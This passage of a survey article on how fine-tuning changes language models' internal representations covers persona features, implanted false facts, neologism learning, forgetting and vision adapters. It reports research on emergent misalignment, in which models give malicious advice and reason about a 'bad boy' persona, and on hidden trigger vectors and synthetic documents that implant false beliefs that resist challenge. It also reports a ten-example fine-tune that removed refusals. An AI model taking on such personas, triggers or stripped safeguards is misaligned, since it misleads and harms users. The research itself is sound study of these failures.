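A general rise in the score of "vermilion" can't be the whole explanation either, because it would multiply the word's odds by the same factor in prompts about countries and jobs. Training may instead tie the keyword more to the form of the question than to its subject. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the key entities in a question, so that it relies too much on the surrounding words. A model that gives less weight to "sand" would rely mostly on "the color is", and it learned from the new text to continue similar words with "vermilion". That would be consistent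 with the effect being limited to one theme. But those experiments used a different dataset, and Sun and colleagues did not trace the circuits involved. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes a related kind of error to overlapping representations of similar things.

### A narrow dataset and a broad persona

A model can carry a way of answering from its training data into unrelated contexts, just as it can a newly learned word. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models trained to give false answers about one subject, so that they forget the truth about it, also hallucinated more on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

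Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that code was not essential. Training on 6,000 examples of bad advice on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, had the same effect. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They searched for the features behind the change in four steps.

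1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pre-training, and then kept the SAE fixed.
2. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned replies through the original and the fine-tuned models, and ranked the features by how much their average value had risen. This gave 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of replies became incoherent.
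4. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten directions, and inspected the passages that activated each feature most.

Steering toward the ten features made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to "jailbreak" prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Steering toward the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering toward one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors.

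The proposed explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. When the new data contain bad advice, activating a malicious persona makes that advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The persona's other habits then appear in answers on other subjects. Reinforcement learning, which only rewards or penalises the model's own replies, also caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so the model could probably develop the trait easily from what it had already learned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

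The search could only have found old features, because the dictionary was fixed. Steering the original GPT-4o gives better evidence because, as in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments, a model that had never trained on the bad advice already responded to the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

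Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with public SAEs. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that features for medicine or law would largely cancel out. Models fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned replies to between 17% and 35% of the test questions. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a well-behaved model with a single jailbreak persona feature led it to give misaligned replies to 62%.

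That feature was unusual. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading their labels, and only 20% of these caused misalignment. As a control, they steered with 50 features picked at random from the same pool of features that had risen most.

| Model | Misaligned replies, chosen features | Misaligned replies, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
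| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The figures are averages of each feature's best result with at most 10% incoherent replies. The control shows that not every steering direction produces malice. But how much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict its effect when steered, and most of the features that rose had nothing to do with alignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering away from the feature that most strongly caused misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour, presumably because fine-tuning had made these models misbehave partly through other mechanisms.

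Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for passages that activate the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but the misalignment did appear after fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content. They conclude that the form of a response, or wording typical of a language model, is important in causing it. One possible reason is that a character speaks the malicious lines in a story, whereas the assistant speaks them when answering a question.

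*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different account, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. To distinguish the two accounts, it suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in various personas as it did before. If the assistant still became malicious, a shift toward one persona would be enough to cause the change without a general collapse.

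The speed of recovery supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly strengthens something the model already had. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% with only 35 updates on secure code, each using four examples. The same number of updates on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are at least partly separate.

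A persona feature can also change before behaviour does. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning, but note that their case was easy because they knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was short.

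### One direction, many effects

Emergent misalignment is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model applies something from its training data to prompts that don't mention it. In an early study, *Taken out of context* (2023), models were trained on descriptions of an invented chatbot that speaks German, and they answered in German when prompted as that chatbot.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that some of these effects can arise from very simple mechanisms. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks. In one, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risky. In another, it learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, then had to work out which city the code name stood for, such as Tokyo. In a third, it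 learned to predict the outputs of a function with a random name, then had to describe the function.

The researchers fine-tuned a single MLP layer with LoRA. At each token, LoRA's change to the weights adds a vector to the layer's output. They collected 40 of these vectors, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so the added vectors lay along almost the same line in both texts. This doesn't by itself show that LoRA added the same vector each time, because the absolute cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or on whether they point in the same or opposite directions.

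They therefore replaced the LoRA addition with the average direction, added at a fixed strength, and tested the model again. In the function task, this worked about as well as LoRA in early layers, but less consistently and with weaker generalisation. Training a single vector from scratch worked at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

A constant vector can have wide effects because every later component receives it. If a component takes the dot product of its readout vector *u* with the activation *h*, adding *v* changes the result to

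*u*·(*h* + *v*) = *u*·*h* + *u*·*v*

The extra term *u*·*v*, where *u* is a readout and *v* is the added vector, is the same for every text. Suppose *v* is (2, 0), the readout for choosing a gamble is (1, 0.2) and the readout for calling oneself risky is (0.8, −0.5). Training on gambles then adds 2 to the result for choosing a gamble and 1.6 to the result for calling oneself risky, although the training data contained no requests for the model to describe itself. In the model trained to choose safely, the tokens most aligned with the added direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vector for Tokyo had no such recognisable meaning.

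In the city and function tasks, the trained vector was "constant" in a narrower sense, because the researchers added it only at the code name. It acted more like a definition of the name than a change to the whole model. A natural choice for such a vector, the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name, also worked in early layers. But the trained vectors were very different from it, and those from different random seeds were quite different from one another. Many different vectors could evidently link the code name to the concept. This counts against the idea that training finds a single direction for London, although different vectors in an early layer could still lead to similar activations in later layers.

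Adding the same vector to every prompt can have different effects depending on what the prompt contains. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector, always added at the last token, that made the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to. An attention score is the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one, so shifting the query by Δ adds Δ·*k* to the score. This matters most when an earlier token, such as the trigger, has a key *k* aligned with Δ. When the researchers restored the original queries from the first layer onward, the trigger stopped working. The models also failed a test of whether they could report having a trigger, whether they were trained with LoRA or a single vector. A shared direction therefore explains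 some broad generalisation, but this task doesn't show whether other kinds require more than a shared direction.

### Do implanted facts become ordinary knowledge?

A model needs only one general tendency to call itself risky, whereas a fact about the world should affect many of its conclusions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether false facts implanted in Llama 3.3 70B behave like knowledge from pre-training. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all set in a world where the false fact is true. The target model then trains on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

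Each synthetic document starts with a marker that the model doesn't learn to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model brought up the false fact too readily in answers to unrelated questions, which resembles priming. The researchers compared this method with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly. They used four kinds of false facts.

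| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before they end | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers tested how widely a model applied a fact by giving it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The synthetic documents and the system prompt both affected such answers, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

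The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The system prompt lost much of its effect under these challenges, but models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false facts, except for some of the egregious ones. Having Qwen 3 32B reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. The implanted knowledge could still be inconsistent. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

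Slocum and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to separate true from false general knowledge, and applied it to the implanted facts. Except for the egregious facts, it usually classed the false version as true and the true version as false. But it did the same when the system prompt supplied the facts, even though the prompt's effect had often disappeared when the model was challenged. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence that the model will rely on a fact as it relies on ordinary knowledge.

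In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that would identify the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they did not implant. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

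The facts that passed were those that contradicted the least of what the model already knew. Even before training, the model often treated the invented recent events as plausible, partly because the real events were surprising. Detection may not always indicate disbelief, because the probe also responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text. The experiments suggest that plausible implanted facts can become hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, while those that contradict much of what the model knows remain detectable even when the model uses them in its answers.

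The amount and variety of text probably matter a lot. Mousavi and colleagues found little lasting recall after training on thousands of Wikipedia pages, most about different subjects. Here, by contrast, 40,000 documents supported a single fact. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases generalised less well than training on diverse documents.

### Learning a single new word

Neologism learning makes a much smaller change. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. Each training prompt contains a question followed by a request for a "[new word] answer". It is paired with a reply that has the desired property, such as being one sentence long, and a normal reply to avoid.

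The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the examples − usual score)

Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, compared with 1.2 in the examples. With the new word for single-sentence answers, it wrote about 2, closing 98% of the gap. Across seven properties, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap, although the word for long answers closed only 36%. New words could also work together in one request.

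Because nothing else changes, the new word can act only through mechanisms the model already has. The method therefore gives more direct evidence of reuse than comparing features before and after ordinary training. But it shows only that the model could already do these things when given the right input, not that ordinary training would use the same mechanisms. It also can't cause priming in prompts that leave out the new word, since the model processes them exactly as before. Wang, Engels and colleagues did something similar when they added a vector at a city's code name, but here the vector enters at the embedding.

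Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new word meant. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers, though it had never trained on a description of the word. To check such descriptions, they put them into the prompt in place of the word. Summaries of the model's answers to a longer questionnaire closed 83% of the gap on average, while the one-word synonym it gave most often closed 25%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the summaries, and in some cases it may have inferred the property from the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content.

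In an early version of the experiment, one of Gemma's synonyms for the new single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though few people would read that as a request for a short answer. It also cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models already connected "lack" with brevity, so the researchers had used the new word to find an older association that they probably wouldn't have looked for.

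## What happens to older concepts when new ones are learned?

Neologism learning cannot damage older knowledge, because it trains only the embedding of one new word. Most continued training, however, changes weights that older concepts also depend on, and a model often gets worse at things it used to know. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. If a model that used to name Ottawa as the capital of Canada now answers "Oslo", the change has at least three possible causes.

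| Cause | State of the old knowledge | What could restore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity | The feature is weaker or overlaps more with others | Learning it again |
| Misaligned readout | The feature is intact, but later layers extract it incorrectly | Adjusting the later layers |
| Failed elicitation | The knowledge is still there, but the prompt no longer leads to it | A different prompt, or brief training on other old examples |

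The causes can occur together, and a drop in accuracy looks the same in each case.

### When new data move old features

Masip and colleagues analyse the first two causes in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Its output is the dot product of a readout vector *w* with the sum of all active features. In slightly changed notation, one training step on a new task changes feature *i* on average by

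Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ − βᵢ) *w*

Here η is the learning rate, γⱼ = *w*·φⱼ is how strongly the readout responds to feature *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the average product of the values of features *i* and *j*, and βᵢ is the average product of the target and the value of feature *i*. The bracket compares the model's output when feature *i* is active with the output the new task requires.

Suppose an old feature lies at (1, 0) and the new task's readout vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the feature always has the value 1 and no others are active, the output is 0.6. With a target of 1, the error (output minus target) is −0.4, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the feature to (1.024, 0.032). With a target of −1, the error is 1.6 and the feature moves to (0.904, −0.128), four times as far. Old knowledge is therefore disturbed least by a new task that never activates the old features, and most by one that activates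 them but requires the opposite output.

Masip and colleagues tested the model on five artificial tasks in sequence. Forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but useful in only one. In that case, old features faded and overlapped more with others. Because the old features were useless to the new tasks but did not conflict with them, this comparison did not directly test the predicted worst case. It does show that training creates no pressure to preserve a feature that is active but uninformative.

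Adding readouts made forgetting worse. In an *m*-dimensional space, the features orthogonal to one readout vector span *m* − 1 dimensions, but those orthogonal to *p* readout vectors may span only *m* − *p*. In a language model, all later attention heads and MLP layers take input from the residual stream, which probably leaves few old features orthogonal to all of their readout vectors.

Adding layers also made forgetting worse, even though they were linear and did not let the model compute anything new. Old features lost nearly all their capacity when tasks shared features. When tasks used separate features, most of the capacity survived, but the feature vectors grew and the old readouts received too strong a signal. Separate features, the best case, therefore no longer protect against forgetting in a deep network, because a feature's direction depends on weights in earlier layers, which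 new data can change through other features. Masip and colleagues suspect that depth favours fading in particular, because all the layers must stay coordinated to keep a vector's direction, while any one of them can shrink it.

### Fading in an image classifier

They then looked for these changes in a vision transformer, which processes images. They trained it on five tasks in turn, each with two classes of picture and its own output layer, and fitted a crosscoder to the five resulting checkpoints. For each task, they followed the five features with the highest product of β and γ. These features are both informative and heavily used.

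Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned later ones. The chosen features did not overlap much more than before, but each feature's norm grew while the model learned its task and shrank afterwards. To test whether the readout caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers built a new output layer for each old task from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, so they concluded that the shrinking norms were the main cause.

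The failed repair is fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. By Masip and colleagues' definition, fading reduces a feature's capacity only if the feature overlaps with others. If it doesn't overlap, a stronger readout can compensate, and an output layer retrained on the old images might have recovered more than one assembled from crosscoder directions. Masip and colleagues call the study preliminary and have not tested how far the result depends on the crosscoder. They also found that features in two earlier layers gained capacity, although previous work had reported that early layers stay stable.

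### Knowledge that the prompt no longer elicits

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, describe a model that seemed to forget almost everything but had lost very little. They trained it from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about the same people, and finally on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 updates of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

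To test whether the model had retained the answers, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and retrained each one for an epoch on questions about half of the old people. They then tested it on the other half, whom the retraining hadn't covered. Accuracy was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 updates and 96% for the last one. This test was stricter than the first because it required the complete answer, not just the first token.

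Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task. The first 150 updates changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the original training on questions, which suggests that these updates undid that training. Later updates used different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Freezing the embeddings and the bottom seven layers, and stopping early, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing 20% of the old data into the new raised it to 77%. The model learned over 99% of the new answers in all these cases.

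A similar pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced the refusal rate to 0%, and then training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This recovery is less conclusive than the one with the biographies, because the retraining directly taught the behaviour that the test measured.

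### A shift shared by all the old facts

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for such sudden losses. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute between the groups, so that, for example, people in group A came from one set of cities and people in group B from another. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's sets.

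Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. No text about group A appeared during this training, so the recovery must have come from knowledge the model still had. When the new answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly for both groups, without a collapse.

Prompts about people's home cities share most of their wording, so their activations share a component. The model's early errors on the new people are also similar, because it gives too little probability to group B's cities. Correcting these errors moves the activations for all such prompts, old and new, in the same direction. Suppose the model gives Lisbon, the right answer for someone in group A, a score of 5 and Oslo, a group B city, a score of 2. Adding 4 to the scores of all group B's cities raises Oslo to 6, and the model answers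 wrongly, although the information that separates Lisbon from group A's other cities is intact. This spread of new answers to old prompts resembles priming.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which transformers rescale the activation to a fixed size. If the part specific to one fact is (3, 0), rescaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0). Adding a common shift of (0, 4) makes the activation (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8), so the specific part is 40% weaker. The shift also weakens the specific parts for the new people, which helps at first because those parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift makes them harder to produce, so training reverses it, for the old facts as well. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the final decline.

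During the collapse, the activations still contain information about the old facts, but the readout no longer produces the right answers. So when a model fails to give a fact it learned earlier, the cause may often be a misaligned readout that affects many facts at once.

An intervention by Palit and colleagues supports this account. They averaged the change in scores over group A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

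They also tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 real facts it had recalled correctly before further training. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and countries, its accuracy on the old facts collapsed, recovered and then gradually declined. When they trained it on which companies make certain real products, its accuracy on the old facts never recovered. They think this is because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and training doesn't reverse it.

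For both kinds of new facts, removing the largest single direction from every weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on new facts. Palit and colleagues tested this on only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

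### Concept circuits

A concept such as "dog" connects many facts, and forgetting may affect them together. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* examines this with the FICO dataset. The researchers chose 500 concrete concepts, like "dog", and 500 abstract ones, like "love", and took facts about them from ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday knowledge. GPT-5 replaced every name with an invented one, and the researchers kept only one answer for each relation, so that no concept was just a real one renamed. This left 3,075 facts, with 30 training examples each.

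In the first stage they trained a model on these facts, and in the second on invented biographies, which contain no facts about the concepts. They used GPT-2 Large, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base. For each concept they averaged the model's score for the right answers (before its conversion into probabilities), using wordings that had not appeared in training, and calculated

learning = score after stage 1 − score before stage 1

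forgetting = score after stage 1 − score after stage 2

For each of 500 concepts, they then used EAP-IG to find a single circuit that kept at least 70% of the model's performance on all the facts about that concept. Four measures describe the shape of these circuits. The table gives each measure's rank correlations with learning and forgetting in GPT-2 Large, and the same correlations for random graphs with the same number of edges.

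| Measure | What it describes | Learning | Forgetting | Random graph: learning | Random graph: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Share of possible edges that are present | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Mean k-core | Depth of the densely connected core | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Spread of eigenvector centrality | Concentration of connections around a few hubs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
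| Global efficiency | Shortness of the paths between components | 0.41 | 0.43 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The near-zero results for random graphs suggest that the number of edges alone does not produce the correlations. In the other three models, the correlations for density and k-core were between 0.32 and 0.42, but the correlations for eigenvector centrality were only 0.15 to 0.18 in the two Llama models.

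A rank correlation compares the order of the concepts on two measures and equals 1 when the orders are identical. Squaring 0.45 gives 0.20, so a straight-line relation between the ranks accounts for about a fifth of their variation. The correlations also don't show that dense circuits cause learning or forgetting. For instance, concepts with many familiar answers might be easy to learn and also have dense circuits. Testing for a causal effect would require changing a circuit's shape without changing the facts.

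The correlations with forgetting also add less than they seem to, because the formulas for learning and forgetting both include the score after stage 1. Suppose two concepts start at a score of 2 and return to 2 after the biographies. If one reaches 20 in between and the other 15, their learning values are 18 and 13, and so are their forgetting values. Something close to this happened in GPT-2 Large. The 20% of concepts it learned best averaged 21.27 after stage 1 and then lost 20.95 of that. Concepts that gained more had more to lose, so a measure that predicts learning would also predict forgetting, even if it were unrelated to how fragile a concept is.

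All four measures of the circuits' shape rose sharply during the first one and a half epochs of training on the concepts and levelled off after about the fifth. When training on the biographies began, they rose again briefly, then declined. The researchers suggest that the old circuits first become entangled with the new material and then weaken, but they did not test this.

### Interference and transfer

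Concepts can also interfere with each other when a model learns them together. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers trained each target concept alongside the 100 concepts most similar to it, 100 of middling similarity or the 100 least similar. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the concepts' facts. GPT-2 Large gave the target's correct answers an average probability of 0.575 when the other concepts were the most similar, 0.672 when they were of middling similarity and 0.759 when they were the least similar.

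Similar concepts also share more words, so the researchers ran a control in which the target and its companions had no answer words in common. Similar companions still lowered the probability by 11.6 percentage points compared with dissimilar ones. Shared answers had helped slightly, since removing them lowered the probability by 2.2 points. This fits the analysis by Masip and colleagues, in which shared features do harm when the tasks need different outputs from them. Two similar invented animals probably activate many of the same features, but the model has to give different answers about them.

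In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of 100 made little difference, with probabilities between 85.1% and 86.7%. With groups of 20, the order was clear again, at 78.1%, 84.6% and 88.9%, but the gap was largest in the middle of training and then narrowed. Larger models may therefore learn similar concepts more slowly without ending up much worse at them. Circuits of similar concepts also shared more edges, which is consistent with competition for the same pathway but doesn't prove it.

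Earlier learning can also help. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* sorts facts into five types, such as what category a thing belongs to, what its parts are and what it can do. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on one type and then on another, and compared the result with a model that had trained on biographies first for the same number of steps:

transfer = (score after related facts − score after biographies) ÷ |score after biographies|

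Training on categories first improved the later score for synonyms and antonyms by 63.74%. Training first on facts about properties and uses helped with categories much more than the reverse order did.

This percentage is hard to interpret because these scores have no natural zero. A rise from 10 to 16.374 is a gain of 63.74%, but if every possible answer's score were 10 points higher, the probabilities would be the same and the gain would be 32%. Training on related facts, unlike training on the biographies, may also have made the invented names and the sentence style familiar. That could explain part of the benefit, though probably not why the benefit varied so much with the order.

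Across the 20 ordered pairs of types, transfer tended to be greater the more the final circuit differed from the one that formed after training on the biographies, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Useful earlier training therefore seems to lead the model to compute the answers in a different way, rather than to form the same circuit sooner.

### Choosing what to replay

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which means mixing some old examples into the new training data. The researchers tested whether circuits can help choose these examples. They trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts from the AntiLeak dataset, ranked the concepts by the density of their circuits, and replayed the densest ones while training the model on biographies. They compared this with choosing concepts at random and with choosing those that produced the largest gradients.

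| Share of concepts replayed | Random choice | Largest gradients | Densest circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.76% | 15.17% | 22.49% |
| 5% | 40.39% | 41.96% | 51.58% |
| 10% | 60.94% | 59.57% | 69.15% |
| 50% | 82.48% | 81.90% | 86.48% |

The table shows accuracy on the AntiLeak facts after training on the biographies, which was 1.93% without replay. Choosing what to replay by circuit density gave the highest accuracy at every level. Finding the circuits of all 7,140 concepts took 83 minutes on one GPU, compared with 11 minutes for the gradients, but this had to be done only once. The researchers tested the method on only one small model and one dataset.

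In the first row, replaying 1% of the concepts at random raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points, and choosing them by density raised it by about 20. Unless the chosen concepts had far more facts than average, most of the restored answers must have been about concepts that the model did not see again. A few old examples apparently made other old knowledge accessible, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, which suggests that this knowledge had not been erased. Replaying concepts with dense circuits may therefore help because they are good reminders of the old task, rather than because they are the concepts most at risk.

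A multiple-choice test supports this. After training on the biographies, the model chose the right answer from four options on 40.0% of 994 questions, down from 92.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had kept some knowledge that it almost never produced when completing sentences. The researchers also grouped the concepts into fifths by eigenvector centrality, and the share of answers lost fell steadily from 67.6% in the first fifth to 50.9% in the last. They do not say which fifth has the highest centrality. If the first has the lowest, as is usual, this result would contradict the positive correlation between centrality and forgetting.

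### Facts that come and go while the loss falls

The loss on the new documents does not show any of this. Mousavi and colleagues trained models on updated Wikipedia pages and, after every epoch, asked them ten questions about each of 100 people and places. They counted an entity as acquired when its average score reached 60% and as forgotten when the score fell back below 60%. The loss fell throughout, but the models kept acquiring entities and then forgetting them. With standard LoRA training, OLMo-7B forgot up to seven entities in a single epoch. Some of these changes may be minor, since a drop from 61% to 59% counts as forgetting.

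Because the loss averages over every token, it can fall while a fact disappears. Suppose that on a page of 1,000 tokens, the probability of one crucial name drops from 0.5 to 0.05. This adds 2.3 to the page's total loss, but lowering the loss on each of the other tokens by 0.01 subtracts about 10. The questions are also not part of the training text, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model can answer them.

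Mousavi and colleagues tried several remedies. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions preserved its general skills, but the model learned almost nothing new. Penalising departures from the previous epoch's model kept the most entities, about 28 in OLMo, though the model still lost some. Adding labels to names, or leaving out pages about entities the model had already learned, did not make learning stable either. The researchers recommend deciding when to stop training by testing the model's knowledge instead of watching the loss.

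The researchers conclude that training continually overwrites new knowledge, but their tests do not rule out that the models kept the facts and failed to produce them when asked. The models had been trained to follow instructions, while the continued training used plain documents. General skills dropped in the first epoch under every method except the one that penalized divergence from the original model. In a 100-epoch run on the main pages, Llama 1B's accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. The scoring program took the first answer letter it found in each reply, so a model that knew the answer but no longer kept to the format could be marked wrong. Briefly retraining the later checkpoints on questions about half of the entities, then testing them on the other half, would show how many of the facts they seemed to forget were still there.

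## How does a language model take in images?

All the new material so far has been text. A picture enters a language model as vectors produced by two extra components, the vision encoder and the projector introduced in the first section.

### From picture to vectors

CLIP is a common choice of vision encoder. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In the model that Naghashyar and colleagues study, the picture comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier positions, so information can pass from the picture to the question's tokens but not the reverse.

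The language model may need no training to take in images. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector, using captioned pictures, for nine combinations of encoder and language model. They used the usual next-token prediction loss, computed only on the caption. An automated judge gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained public model. Even DINOv2, an encoder never trained on text, produced usable vectors, though captions from the models that used it averaged only 4.4.

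This makes pictures an unusually clear case of a separate data source entering an existing representation. They enter at known positions, through one known component, in a form the language model was not trained on. A researcher can blank out the picture while keeping the question, or study the picture's positions separately from the text's. Neither is possible with a biography of an invented person, because its new facts are written in ordinary words.

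### An early case: remapping in CLIP

CLIP can also classify pictures without a language model, by choosing the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied what changes inside CLIP when it adapts to a specialised task. They adapted it with MaPLe, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that are fed to both encoders alongside their usual input. Their SAE had 49,152 features and covered the second-to-last layer of the image encoder.

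For each class in 11 datasets, the researchers listed the features that were active most often before and after adaptation. On a set of flower pictures, accuracy on the classes used for training rose from 56% to 88%, yet the lists hardly changed. On average, about 11 features per class stayed on the list and 0.01 joined it. Satellite images were the main exception, with 6.9 features staying, 0.5 dropping out and 4.1 joining.

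The researchers then kept only the leading features in the reconstruction. With the same number of features, the adapted model still classified better than the original. They concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. MaPLe can make these connections partly by moving the vectors for the class names, since it also changes the text encoder's input. But the study was unlikely to find new features, because the weights were frozen and the dictionary came from the original model.

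### Where picture vectors begin to resemble language

The same question arises for a language model, where the new vectors have to work with features learned from text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) froze both CLIP and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and trained a single linear map between them. Because Gemma did not change, they could apply existing SAEs for its 26 layers. At each layer they measured the reconstruction error and the share of features that were active. They also asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched anything in the picture. For comparison, they gave Gemma the relevant information in words.

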